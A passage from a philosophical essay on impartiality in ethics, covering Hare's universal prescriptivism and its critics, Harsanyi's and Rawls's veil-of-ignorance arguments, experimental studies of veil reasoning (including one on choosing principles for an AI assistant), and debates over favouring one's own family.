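The idea of jailing every debtor isn't contradictory, but B can't accept it because he doesn't want to go to prison. Hare said the argument needs four things: the facts, the logic of "ought", B's inclinations, and enough imagination for B to see what prison would be like. He compared the method to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers test a hypothesis by looking for a consequence that turns out to be false. B tests his moral judgement by looking for a consequence he can't accept.

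The argument doesn't need C to exist, because Hare's test covers imaginary cases as well as real ones. If it covered only real cases, rich people could escape it as long as they stayed rich.

However, the last step seems to give a veto to anyone the judgement would harm, even a convicted fraudster. Hare replied that a judge must consider everyone her sentence affects, including the people the fraudster would otherwise go on to cheat. That is sensible, but it means weighing the fraudster's objection against their interests, and the case of the debtors doesn't show how to do that.

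### The bicycle and the parking space

Hare supplied the weighing in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His example is a driver who can park only by moving someone else's bicycle, which its owner would rather he left alone. We can give these preferences numbers. The driver wants the space with strength 5, and the owner wants her bicycle left alone with strength 2. Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, breaks Hare's whole argument into 11 steps, of which these are the core:

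1. **Know the facts.** The driver finds out what the owner wants and how strongly she wants it.
2. **Represent her position.** He imagines being in her place with her preferences, as Mackie's third stage requires. In that place he too would want the bicycle left alone, with strength 2.
3. **Acquire the preference.** Hare held that the driver can't fully know this unless he *now* wants, with strength 2, that the bicycle be left alone if he is ever in exactly her position.
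4. **Universalise.** Whatever he says ought to happen here, he must also say ought to happen in the imaginary case where he owns the bicycle. He therefore needs one answer for both cases.
5. **Weigh.** He can sincerely say "ought" only of what he prefers on balance. He has a preference of strength 5 for moving the bicycle and one of strength 2 against, so he concludes that he ought to move it.

Hare then reversed the roles. The owner starts with a preference of strength 2 for leaving the bicycle where it is. When she imagines being in the driver's position, she acquires a preference of strength 5 for moving it, so she reaches the same verdict. If three bicycles with different owners are in the way, the driver has to imagine being each owner in turn.

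| Who is judging | Strength for moving | Strength against moving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, one bicycle | 5 (his own) | 2 (acquired) | Move it |
| Owner of the one bicycle | 5 (acquired) | 2 (her own) | Move it |
| Driver, three bicycles | 5 (his own) | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 (acquired) | Leave them |

Nobody has a veto now. The owner of the single bicycle objects and loses, just as the fraudster may object to his sentence and still go to prison. But the verdict comes from adding up preferences, which is what a preference utilitarian does. (Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, counting each according to its strength.)

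G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found a gap between the third step and the fifth. After the third step, the driver wants to move the bicycle in the actual case and wants it left alone in an imaginary case where he owns it. Both wishes could be granted, so they do not yet conflict. The fourth step has to create the conflict by requiring a single answer for both cases. Even then, he might care more about the actual case, and Hare can rule this out only if the third step is true at full strength.

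### Does knowing what she wants make him want it?

Allan Gibbard called the principle behind the third step "conditional reflection". It implies only that the driver has a preference about what should happen to *him* in the owner's place, which is different from feeling sympathy for her or wanting her to be happy. *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) treats the principle as the most dramatic change in Hare's theory. In 1963 Hare had tried to get everything he needed from the logic of moral words, but now he also needed a claim about what it is to know another person's preferences.

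The claim is most convincing for pain. If I say that I know exactly how much a burn would hurt but don't mind whether I get burnt, you may well doubt that I know. The claim is less convincing for preferences that depend on a person's values. Suppose a pacifist learns that if he had grown up among army officers, he would badly want to fight a duel over an insult. He may fully understand that desire and still hope that someone would stop him from acting on it.

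Hare thought we can't keep this kind of distance from a preference that we fully represent as our own. Daskal is unsure whether we can. Hare treated talk of preferences and talk of prescriptions as interchangeable, because he took a prescription to express a preference. Daskal separates them and bases a more modest argument on what people would prescribe.

The difference matters for people who think too little of themselves. Imagine Ruth grew up believing her own needs hardly count, so she minds losing her £400 with a strength of only 1. On Hare's version, Tom acquires a preference of strength 1 and finds it easy to outweigh. On Daskal's version, if Tom thinks Ruth fails to recognise her own worth, he may have to give her interests more weight than she does. This is a better answer, though it relies on a judgement about Ruth's worth, which Hare had hoped to avoid. Daskal accepts that the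 restricted argument doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself.

Coetzee also questions who the person in the imaginary case is. If the driver has the owner's body, history, tastes and wishes, nothing of him seems to be left, and it is hard to see why he should treat her wishes as his own. Hare answered that "I" is partly prescriptive, so that thinking of someone as *me* already involves taking that person's preferences as mine. Sobel, in *'Objective Prescriptions', A Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism*, denies that this is part of what the word means. The driver could say, "If I were she, I would want it left alone," and add that this is a fact about her, not about himself.

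### Comparing his 5 with her 2

The numbers in the bicycle case are comparable only if they measure the driver's and the owner's preferences on the same scale, and the two people's choices can't establish that they do. Suppose the owner's choices show that she would mind a broken lamp twice as much as a moved bicycle. We could write these as 4 and 2 or as 12 and 6, and both pairs would fit her choices. But with the second pair, her objection to moving the bicycle has strength 6, which exceeds the driver's 5, so the bicycle stays where it is. James Griffin wrote about comparisons of well-being between people in *Hare and Critics* (1988), a volume of essays on Hare's book.

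Hare's method turns a comparison between two people's preferences into a comparison within one person. Once the driver has represented the owner's preference, he holds both preferences himself and can ask which is stronger, as he does when he can't decide between going out and going to bed. The method requires him to represent her preference accurately, but it doesn't show him whether he has. If he is late for work, he will probably imagine her preference as weaker than it is.

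Anyone who takes other people's interests into account has to make some such comparisons. A parent with one quiet room and two children revising for exams has to judge which child needs it more, and often judges well. The comparisons are easier when the difference is large, as between a wish to park nearby and a wish not to lose a leg. The method isn't precise enough to settle close cases, such as 5 against 6.

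### The amoralist

B could also escape by giving up moral judgement. He could jail A without claiming that he ought to, or that A deserves it. Hare conceded that logic cannot compel such a person, whom philosophers call an amoralist. Lebon notes that the concession also covers someone who uses moral words only to say that nothing is required, as in "It is not the case that I ought to let A go."

Hare's answer was that amoralism is imprudent. He thought that if we brought up a child with only that child's interests at heart, we would teach the child to be moral. Most people aren't clever enough to keep up a pretence of honesty for a lifetime.

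Lebon objects that a selfish person would rank the possibilities differently. He would most prefer a world where everyone else is moral and he isn't, then one where everyone is moral, including him, and last one where nobody is. His own selfishness will rarely stop everyone else from being moral, since one person who cheats on his taxes doesn't cause millions of others to cheat.

The law narrows the gap between prudence and morality by punishing theft, and affection narrows it further, because most people want some others to do well. But the law doesn't punish people for hurting each other's feelings, and affection can sometimes work against morality. A parent who cares deeply about a child may still override what the child wants.

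Hare's argument is about which character it is in a person's interest to have, so one profitable theft doesn't refute it. It gives most people a fair reason not to become amoralists, but the reason is weak for someone powerful enough not to need anyone's trust, such as the king with the fund. As an amoralist, he would still lose the ability to complain that someone who robbed him acted wrongly, though he could call the police.

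### Can the meaning of "ought" lead to utilitarianism?

Hare traced the equal weighting of preferences to universalisability, because a universal principle can't pick out individuals. Gale replies that equal weighting doesn't follow, because we can treat like cases alike while giving some people's preferences extra weight, provided we always favour the same *kind* of person.

For example, the driver might hold that an owner's wishes about her own property count three times as much. Her 2 becomes a 6, so he leaves the bicycle alone. This principle doesn't refer to any particular person, and he can also apply it when the bicycle is his. Many people would prefer it to Hare's.

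Hare's best reply relies on conditional reflection. If the driver has acquired a preference of exactly strength 2, he can't treat it as a 6 just by citing a principle. He would need a further preference, say for respecting property, and that counts only as much as he (or anyone else affected) actually feels it. So the dispute depends on the third step. Anyone who accepts that step at full strength has accepted most of the case for utilitarianism, but there is little reason to accept equal weights if you doubt it.

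Oliveira describes the change between the two books in similar terms. In 1963 Hare argued only that universal prescriptivism is consistent with utilitarianism, which leaves room for other moral theories, but in 1981 he seems to have argued that it implies utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hare, though admiring, says that posterity is unlikely to accept the theory as logically valid.

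Hare also claimed Kant as an ally. Hare (1997) argued in *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?* that willing a maxim as a universal law means willing it for every situation of the same kind, including those in which I occupy the other roles. I can't do this unless I am prepared to suffer whatever people in those roles suffer. Hare concluded that I can will only maxims that do best, impartially, for everyone affected.

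Hare thought Kant's argument about false promises was weak. Tom could will that people break promises whenever they are in exactly his situation, where they can get away with it and promising would survive. Hare preferred another argument from the *Groundwork*, that the person who receives a false promise can't share the purpose of the person who makes it. Ruth doesn't want to lose her money to a lie, so Tom can't treat her ends as his own and still deceive her.

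*Why Kant Could not Have Been a Utilitarian* (2005) responds that Kant's theory would not be utilitarian even if it gave the same practical advice as utilitarianism. On this view, Kant's account of value is opposed to utilitarianism, and utilitarianism has no place for rational contradiction as the source of moral demands.

Rawls complained that utilitarians don't take seriously the distinction between persons. Hare found the objection hard to understand. Utilitarians know that Tom and Ruth are two people, and giving equal weight to their equal preferences seemed fair to him. But a larger example makes the complaint easier to see. Suppose a new road would take one man's home, which he wants to keep with strength 50, and would save each of 26 drivers a detour that they mind with strength 2. The drivers' preferences add up to 52, so Hare's method favours building the road. If all these preferences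 belonged to one person, it would make sense for him to accept the loss for the sake of the gains, but here the man who loses his home gets none of the gains.

### The fanatic

B gave up his judgement because he didn't want to go to prison, but a fanatic would keep his. In Hare's example, a Nazi wants to exterminate the Jews, and when someone proves to him that he is Jewish, he agrees that he and his family should go to the camps. He applies his principle consistently and accepts the instruction that follows from it.

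In 1963 Hare replied that pure fanatics are very rare. Oliveira explains that Hare distinguished them from a much larger group of impure fanatics, who reason badly, don't know the facts, or can't imagine what they are doing to their victims. Impure fanatics would probably change their minds if someone corrected the mistake. A pure fanatic makes no such mistake and still holds to his ideal. Hare admitted that he couldn't use his theory to show a logical error in a pure fanatic's reasoning.

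Hare thought that pure fanatics do most of their damage by winning over people who are not fanatics. They do this by hiding facts, spreading falsehoods and stirring up emotions that cloud the imagination, so he thought the remedy was to teach people how moral argument works. This is reasonable practical advice, but the theory still can't explain what is wrong with a Nazi who would accept his own death.

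By 1981 Hare believed he had an answer in conditional reflection. If the fanatic fully represents his victims' situation, he acquires their preferences and has to weigh them against his ideal. Suppose the ideal has strength 20, and each of three victims wants to live with strength 10. His preferences are then 30 to 20 against killing them. If he still claims to prefer killing them on balance, either he hasn't fully represented their situation or he isn't sincere.

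His only other option is to say that his ideal is stronger than everything that weighs against it. Hare accepted that, if this were true, the ideal should prevail, because a utilitarian would reach the same conclusion. He thought this would never happen in practice, since nobody's ideal is strong enough to outweigh so many lives.

The consequence is worse than Hare made it sound, because fanatics can act together. Two persecutors with ideals of strength 20 each outweigh the three victims by 40 to 30. Oliveira points out that counting the preferences of everyone else the killing indirectly affects would usually restore the right verdict. But it would do so only because most people happen to oppose murder.

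Some utilitarians, among them John Harsanyi, avoid the problem by leaving antisocial preferences out of the sum, which removes the persecutors' 40. But someone must first make a moral judgement about which preferences are antisocial, and Hare's method was supposed to produce moral judgements without relying on any.

Hare's 1981 reply therefore depends on conditional reflection. Anyone who rejects conditional reflection is left with his 1963 reply, that pure fanatics are possible but rare. I think the earlier reply is safer, because it claims no more than Hare could show.

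### The archangel and the prole

Nobody could carry out all this weighing before every decision. Hare described an imaginary being who could, and called it an archangel. It has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses such as partiality to itself. The prole, at the other extreme, has those weaknesses to a high degree and can't do this kind of thinking at all. Real people fall in between, and where they fall varies with the occasion.

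Hare therefore distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as "Keep your promises" and "Don't lie". At the critical level, they weigh everyone's preferences, as in the bicycle case. They need critical thinking to choose which principles to live by and teach, and to decide what to do when principles conflict or a situation is entirely new. The rest of the time, stopping to calculate would usually lead to worse results.

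Tom's case shows why. Suppose he wants the money with strength 6, and Ruth minds the loss and the lie with a combined strength of 7. The false promise is then wrong. But if Tom needed the money for a child's medicine, his desire might have a strength of 9, and the same calculation would permit the lie. Tom makes the calculation himself, and he is short of money, in a hurry and inclined to think well of himself. Someone like that will often put his desire at 9 when it is really 6. He and his friends will do better if he has learned to find lying to a friend almost unthinkable.

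Sobel points out that when we use the archangel as a guide, we should ask what it would advise us to do, given what we are like, rather than what it would do in our place. Sobel's example is a troubled friend who is abusive to anyone who visits him. An archangel would put up with the abuse and comfort him. I might lose my temper and make him feel worse, so the right advice to me may be to stay at home.

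People who have been brought up well also feel bad about breaking a principle when they are right to break it. In a lecture reproduced on the Tanner Lectures (2024) website, Hare discusses a naval commander who decides that he ought to drop depth charges on a submarine, although there are survivors in the water. We would think worse of him if he felt no anguish. Similarly, someone who has learned never to break promises can't undo that upbringing when breaking one is right, so his guilt is not evidence that he judged wrongly.

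Bernard Williams objected that the two levels can't coexist in one mind, because people who came to see honesty as a device for satisfying preferences would soon lose their commitment to it. Hare answered that anyone who has tried to live a good life knows that a person can treat honesty as sacred in daily life and still recognise that showing it to be a virtue takes further thought. *Why Kant Could not Have Been a Utilitarian* adds that Kant would have rejected the separation, because he thought people use the supreme principle of morality in their ordinary judgements. Kant's borrower applies the test at the moment of temptation, which is when Hare trusted people's calculations least.

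The two levels make it harder to test an everyday verdict. Suppose the neighbour says that Tom was wrong to lie, and still says so when we change the story so that his need outweighs Ruth's loss. At the critical level, her answer is wrong. But she may be relying on a principle against deceiving friends that an archangel would want her to have, and Hare would not want her to abandon it because of one invented case. To find out whether she reasons impartially, we would also have to ask her why people should have that principle, and whether she would still want them to have it if she needed the medicine.

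## Judging as someone who could be anyone affected

Hare's driver starts from his own position and then imagines being the bicycle's owner. Other philosophers have tried to reach an impartial verdict by describing a judge who either has no stake in the case or doesn't know which stake is hers.

### Smith's spectator and Sidgwick's universe

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith advised people in a conflict to look at it through the eyes of "a third person who has no particular connection with either" side. Philosophers call this person the impartial spectator. The neighbour who likes Ruth and dislikes Tom isn't impartial, but she can ask what a stranger who had heard the whole story would say about the loan.

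Two centuries later Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer" who knows all the non-moral facts and has no particular interests or emotions. Richard Brandt objected that it isn't clear why a being without interests would support any moral system. We could make the observer compassionate and wise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality points out that people who aren't wise themselves won't know what a wise observer would choose. The definition also becomes circular if the observer is right by definition and "right" means whatever the observer decides.

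Sidgwick held that everyone's good counts equally from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not just at some part of it. Thomas Nagel accepts that people can take up this point of view when they think about the world, but doubts that it should govern everything they do, since each has their own life to live.

Marilyn Friedman objected that, in practice, nobody who tries to take up such a standpoint can independently confirm that she has succeeded. The neighbour may sincerely believe that she is judging as a stranger would while her liking for Ruth affects her verdict. John Harsanyi and John Rawls relied less on the judge's detachment. In their thought experiments, she may care how she herself will fare but lacks the information she would need to favour herself.

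### Anonymity

Suppose a town has to choose between two policies. Policy A gives the people in three positions 100, 80 and 10 units of well-being, and policy B gives them 60, 50 and 40. An impartial ranking of such policies shouldn't depend on who occupies which position. Economists call this condition anonymity. If (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the well-being of n people, and ~ means "is exactly as good as", a ranking is anonymous when, for every way π of rearranging the people,

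(x₁, …, xₙ) ~ (x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

So (100, 80, 10) has to be exactly as good as (10, 100, 80). A rule that counted the first person's well-being twice would break this condition, because it would score the first list at 290 and the second at 200.

One anonymous rule is to choose the policy with the higher average, which is A, at 63.3 against 50 for B. Another is to choose the policy under which the worst-off person does better, comparing the next-worst-off if there is a tie. This rule selects B, where the worst-off person has 40, against 10 under A. Neither rule's choice changes when the people trade places, so impartiality in this sense doesn't determine which rule to use.

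Anonymity excludes very little. It allows even a rule that always selects the policy with the lower total. We can exclude that rule by requiring that a policy counts as better if it benefits someone and harms nobody, but this requirement doesn't decide between A and B, since each is better for somebody.

In another way, anonymity is too strict, because the lists contain only well-being. Brad Hooker's manager, who pays workers in proportion to what they contributed, cares which worker gets the larger share. To call him impartial, we would have to add each worker's contribution to the list and move it with the worker.

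### Harsanyi: an equal chance of being anyone

The economist William Vickrey in 1945 and Harsanyi in 1953 proposed that the judge should compare policies as if she had an equal chance of being each person affected. Vickrey compared her to an immigrant choosing a country without knowing what income she will have there. She keeps her own tastes in this comparison, but from 1955 Harsanyi required the judge to imagine having the other person's tastes as well, as Mackie's third stage does.

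The judge then works out each policy's expected utility, by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Where uᵢ(x) is the utility of policy x to person i, this comes to

W(x) = (1/n) × (u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x))

If the well-being figures are utilities, this is the average rule, so she chooses A. She reaches utilitarianism by a different argument from Hare's, which required imagining each position in turn.

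Harsanyi assumes that she follows the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which utilities already include a person's attitude to risk. The formula therefore need not make her reckless, even though she accepts a one-in-three chance of ending up with 10. Suppose the figures were incomes in thousands of pounds, and each doubling of income added the same amount of utility. The policy with the higher average utility would then be the one whose incomes had the larger product. Policy A gives 100 × 80 × 10 = 80,000 and B gives 60 × 50 × 40 = 120,000, so she would choose B. But if the figures are already utilities, she can't count her dislike of risk again.

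A problem with this reply is that the utilities describe how someone chooses between gambles and may not measure how well her life goes.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, divides Harsanyi's argument for the equal chance into two steps, from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and from ignorance to equal probabilities. The second step relies on an old principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing about them. But the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Under policy A, a judge could distinguish three positions and give each a probability of one third, or distinguish only "comfortable" and "poor" and give each a half. If she thought she had a 60 per cent chance of being worst off and a 20 per cent chance of being in each other position, B would have the higher expected utility, by 46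 to 42.

Harsanyi also has to assume that all judges agree on how being one person under a policy compares with being another. Mongin shows that if they disagree, each judge gets her own utilitarian formula. Mongin thinks Harsanyi doesn't adequately defend the assumption that judges agree, and concludes that the theorem falls short of deriving utilitarianism from impartiality.

Harsanyi also proved a result that doesn't use a veil, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, call the Social Aggregation Theorem. If each person's preferences and society's ranking of gambles both follow expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights need not be equal, so Karni and Weymark (2024) add an impartiality axiom for cases in which two people have opposite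 preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The resulting theory rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. Impartiality is needed only to make the weights equal, because the assumptions about gambles already lead to a sum.

### Rawls: choosing without odds

The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know general facts about history and the world, but not who they are, what their society is like, or what they consider a good life. They choose principles for society's main institutions, so Rawls didn't mean the veil to settle whether one person wronged another.

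Rawls argued that they would first secure the greatest equal liberty for everyone. They would then allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst off, a rule he called the difference principle. If A and B respect everyone's liberties equally, and the figures measure what the difference principle distributes, they would choose B.

Rawls denied that people choosing behind the veil of ignorance could use probabilities. They have no grounds for thinking that each position is equally likely, so they can't calculate an average. He thought they would do better to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. His other reasons were that they would care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and that some of the alternatives might leave them in a position they could hardly accept.

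Harsanyi considered maximin absurd as a rule for decisions. His example was a New Yorker who is offered a much better job in Chicago but would have to fly there. Under maximin, she should stay in her bad job because the plane might crash. Rawls could answer that he proposed the rule only for a single choice that settles people's prospects for life. But even there his argument depends on the numbers. It is persuasive if 10 means destitution and 40 a decent life, and much less so if policy B gives everyone 11, because people would then have good reason to care about what they could gain above the minimum.

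*Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that cognitive biases towards ambiguous risks, where the odds are unclear, affect what people choose behind the veil of ignorance. If so, two people who don't know their own positions in society may still choose different principles.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons applies to Harsanyi's judge too. When she considers policy A, the chance of getting 100 makes up for the risk of getting 10, because both chances are hers. Once the town adopts the policy, the 100 and the 10 go to different people, like the gains and losses from the road that takes one man's home. Harsanyi could reply that whoever ends up with 10 would have accepted the gamble beforehand, although nobody was actually offered it.

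John Taurek went further than Rawls and denied that we can meaningfully add one person's good to another's. He considered a lifeguard who can save either one drowning person or five others, and said the lifeguard should toss a coin so that everyone has an equal chance. Harsanyi's judge, who doesn't know which of the six she is, would disagree. She would have a five-in-six chance of surviving if the lifeguard saved the five, but only a one-in-two chance with the coin.

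Otsuka (2025) similarly argues in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that both Rawls and the utilitarians neglect how particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara get 60, 50 and 40 under policy B, and 40, 60 and 50 under another policy. Anonymity ranks the two policies equally, but Ana may ask why she should have 40 when she could have had 60. Otsuka defends the difference principle by an appeal to reciprocity meant to justify it to each person.

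T. M. Scanlon asks, without using a veil of ignorance, which rules nobody who wants to reach an agreement could reasonably reject. If the same person is worst off under both of the town's policies, she can complain that A gives her 30 less than B would, and the best-off person can complain that B gives him 40 less than A would. Comparing the size of the complaints would favour A, so a defender of B has to argue that a complaint counts for more when it comes from someone who has less.

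### What people choose behind a veil

Psychologists and political scientists have tested what people choose when they don't know their position. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's predictions that people would agree unanimously on a principle and that it would be the difference principle. Small groups discussed several principles and tried to agree on one before learning which income each member would receive under it.

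The groups did agree, but they mostly wanted to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In the town's case, a minimum of 20 would rule out policy A, while a minimum of 5 would allow both policies, and A would be chosen for its higher average. The choice therefore depends on where people set the minimum, which the principle doesn't determine.

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied the veil to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge to his death. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six. They would have a five-in-six chance of living if the man was pushed and a one-in-six chance if he wasn't. Afterwards they judged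 the ordinary version of the dilemma, while a control group judged only that version.

People who had done the veil exercise were more willing to accept the action that saved more lives. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a hospital dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between charities. They also tested whether anchoring on a number, thinking about probabilities or taking other people's perspectives in general could explain the results, and concluded that none of these did. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, give more weight to perspective-taking, and link utilitarian choices in crash dilemmas to access to both sides' perspectives.

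In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues reported two later studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, on the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked people which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but after the veil exercise they supported it. This is better evidence of impartiality than the footbridge answers, because these participants supported a policy that went against their own interest. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who were readier to sacrifice one person for several were no more impartial about matters such as helping distant strangers.

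*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the opposite result. The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer-controlled players that appeared to be human. The group's four fields ranged from sparse to dense. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. One option was "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the dense fields. The other was to collect trees for whichever players were "most disadvantaged" when the round began. The veil group chose before learning which field they had, and the control group chose afterwards.

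| Study | People recruited | Task | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, veil compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with results shown as a chart | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with a movable character | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times as high |
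| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

If half of the control group had chosen to help the worst off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 per cent of the veil group did. The estimates from the smaller studies are very uncertain. In study 1, for example, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6.

The researchers also asked participants which principle they would choose if they had a different field. In study 2, some participants had chosen to help the worst off and received help as a result, but would lose it in the new field. Of these participants, 66 per cent of those in the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those in the control group. Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's claim that people continue to endorse what they chose behind the veil. But the control participants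 in this comparison already knew they were in a sparse field when they chose. Many had probably chosen the principle because it helped them, so it's not surprising that they dropped it when it no longer did.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness, rather than fear of risk, explains the choices. Behind the veil in study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in their choices on one statistical measure, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. However, participants explained their choice only after making it and seeing the results, so those who had chosen to help the most disadvantaged had an obvious reason to write that this was fair. Study 4 is also hard to explain this way, since participants still favoured the worst-off players when they knew those players were bots.

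### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman regard their findings as support for consequentialism, whereas the harvesting studies seem to support Rawls. Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement.

On the footbridge, someone dies whatever we do, so maximin gives a tie. If we break it by comparing the next-worst-off, we should save the five. The average rule gives the same answer. In the ventilator case, suppose the patients are 25 and 65, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Saving the older patient gives lifetimes of 25 and 80 years, and saving the younger gives 80 and 65. The younger patient should get it whether we care about the average lifetime or the shortest one.

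These dilemmas can show that the veil makes people less attached to their own interests, or to a rule against killing one person to save others, but not whether people would choose A or B. Weidinger and colleagues designed their task so that the two rules would conflict, so it provides more evidence about that choice.

The test is still limited. A participant who cared only about her expected bonus should have chosen to collect as many trees as possible, because the computer assigned the fields at random. The bonus was at most £1.50, which is hardly enough to make most people cautious, so those who chose otherwise were probably influenced by something besides risk. The wording may have influenced them, since "disadvantaged" already suggests a moral reason to help, and there was no clear effect in study 5, which removed the descriptions. Participants also couldn't choose a guaranteed minimum,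 the option that Frohlich and colleagues' groups preferred. A better test would describe all three options neutrally and vary how badly off the worst-off person would be.

None of this reproduces Rawls's own veil of ignorance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that he assumes people don't know the odds, whereas their participants had even odds. Rawls was also asking what people ought to choose under ideal conditions, and what most online participants choose can't settle that.

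### Whose standpoint is it?

Some critics think these devices only appear to remove the judge's point of view. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1990 that every standpoint belongs to a particular social position, and that nobody can fully adopt the perspective of someone whose class, race or sex puts them in a different position. She added that people understand a moral problem only from within some social context, and have no motive to solve it unless they care about the outcome.

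Young's argument is strong against anyone who claims to judge from no particular standpoint. But it doesn't show that trying to understand other people is pointless, since people can be more or less wrong about each other. The economist Amartya Sen took from Smith the idea that the judge should seek out as many viewpoints as possible, including those of people far away, and called this open impartiality. He called Rawls's impartiality closed because the people behind the veil all belong to one society and may share its prejudices. Rawls also proposed a veil for representatives of different societies, but it guards more against bias about their own country's power than against prejudices they all share.

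The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected that Rawls paid little attention to justice within the family and often treated the people behind the veil as heads of households. In policy A, for example, the position with 80 might really be a household in which the husband has 75 and his wife has 5. The worst-off person would then have 5, not 10, but anyone counting by household would miss her. Okin didn't reject the veil, because she thought that people who really didn't know their sex would have to examine how families divide work and money. Her objection is to how the positions are described, so a better description can meet it.

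Michael Sandel's objection is harder to answer in this way. He argued that people who don't know their own attachments and values are not neutral judges, because the thought experiment already treats a person as separate from her attachments and values and able to choose among them. Nagel likewise thought that the experiment favours an individualistic idea of a good life. A member of a close religious community may not regard her faith as something she could set aside while choosing principles. In his later work Rawls replied that the veil is only a device for working out political principles, and that people with different values could each accept those principles for their own reasons. This claim is more modest, but the believer may still have no reason of her own to accept the principles.

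Charles Mills, who wrote *The Racial Contract* (1997), objected to Rawls's decision to begin with principles for an ideally just society. People choosing principles for such a society have no reason to ask what is owed to the victims of slavery or segregation. One reply is that Rawls's principles already condemn racial discrimination and the unequal opportunities it leaves behind. Mills thought that repairing past injustice needs its own principles, and he proposed that people behind the veil should know that their society has a history of racial oppression, but not which race they will belong to.

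## Where favouring particular people is justified

Priya is alone on a river bank when she sees her daughter and a stranger's son struggling in the water. She can reach only one of them in time, and she saves her daughter. Few people think she should have ignored which child was hers, even though she wouldn't have known this behind a veil of ignorance.

By Gert's definition, Priya isn't impartial between the two children, but her judgement can still be universalisable. If her principle is that every parent may save their own child first, it refers to no particular person. It also commits her to saying that Leo's father would have been allowed to leave Maya and save Leo, which she can accept even if she hates the thought.

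Her reason, "because she is my daughter", is agent-relative, meaning that it refers back to the person who has it. Leo's father has a reason of the same form to save a different child. Universalisability allows this, because it requires only that people in the same position may act on the same kind of reason. Strict impartiality also requires everyone to have the same aim, such as saving whichever child would benefit most.

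If we swap the children's names but Priya's daughter is still her daughter, the verdict should stay the same. If we make Leo her son and Maya the stranger, it may change. This doesn't show that her principle is right, so we still need an argument that parents may favour their children.

### Godwin's fire

The English philosopher William Godwin thought that we may not favour people because they are close to us. In 1793 he imagined a burning building from which we can rescue either Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write an improving book called *Telemachus*, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, because the book would benefit thousands of people. He held that the choice would be the same if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother, and asked what magic there is in the pronoun "my".

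Someone can reject Godwin's choice without favouring anybody. John Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide whether to save one drowning person or five, would presumably do the same for Fénelon and the chambermaid. We may also doubt that the chambermaid is treated as an equal when she dies for the sake of Fénelon's readers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality notes.

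A man who would save his own mother can say that everyone, including Godwin, may save theirs. He need not claim that his mother matters more than other mothers because she is his. Godwin's question about the pronoun "my" would be a good reply to that claim, but it doesn't settle the remaining disagreement, which is whether being someone's son gives a person a reason that strangers lack.

Choices like the one in Godwin's fire example also arise in everyday life. In 1972 Peter Singer (not the Marcus Singer of the generalisation argument) argued that people in rich countries can prevent deaths by giving money away. If he is right, a parent who pays for a child's weekly piano lessons is making a choice rather like Godwin's, because the money could instead help save a stranger's life.

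### Williams: one thought too many

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible in situations like this to save one's wife, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought that she is his wife would be enough to move him.

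A man who recites a moral principle while his wife is drowning is not a better husband than one who simply jumps in. This is awkward for anyone who tests moral reasoning by asking for principles. The objection is much weaker if we wait until the next day to ask the man who jumped in whether another man could rightly have done the same, since he can answer without having needed the principle in order to act.

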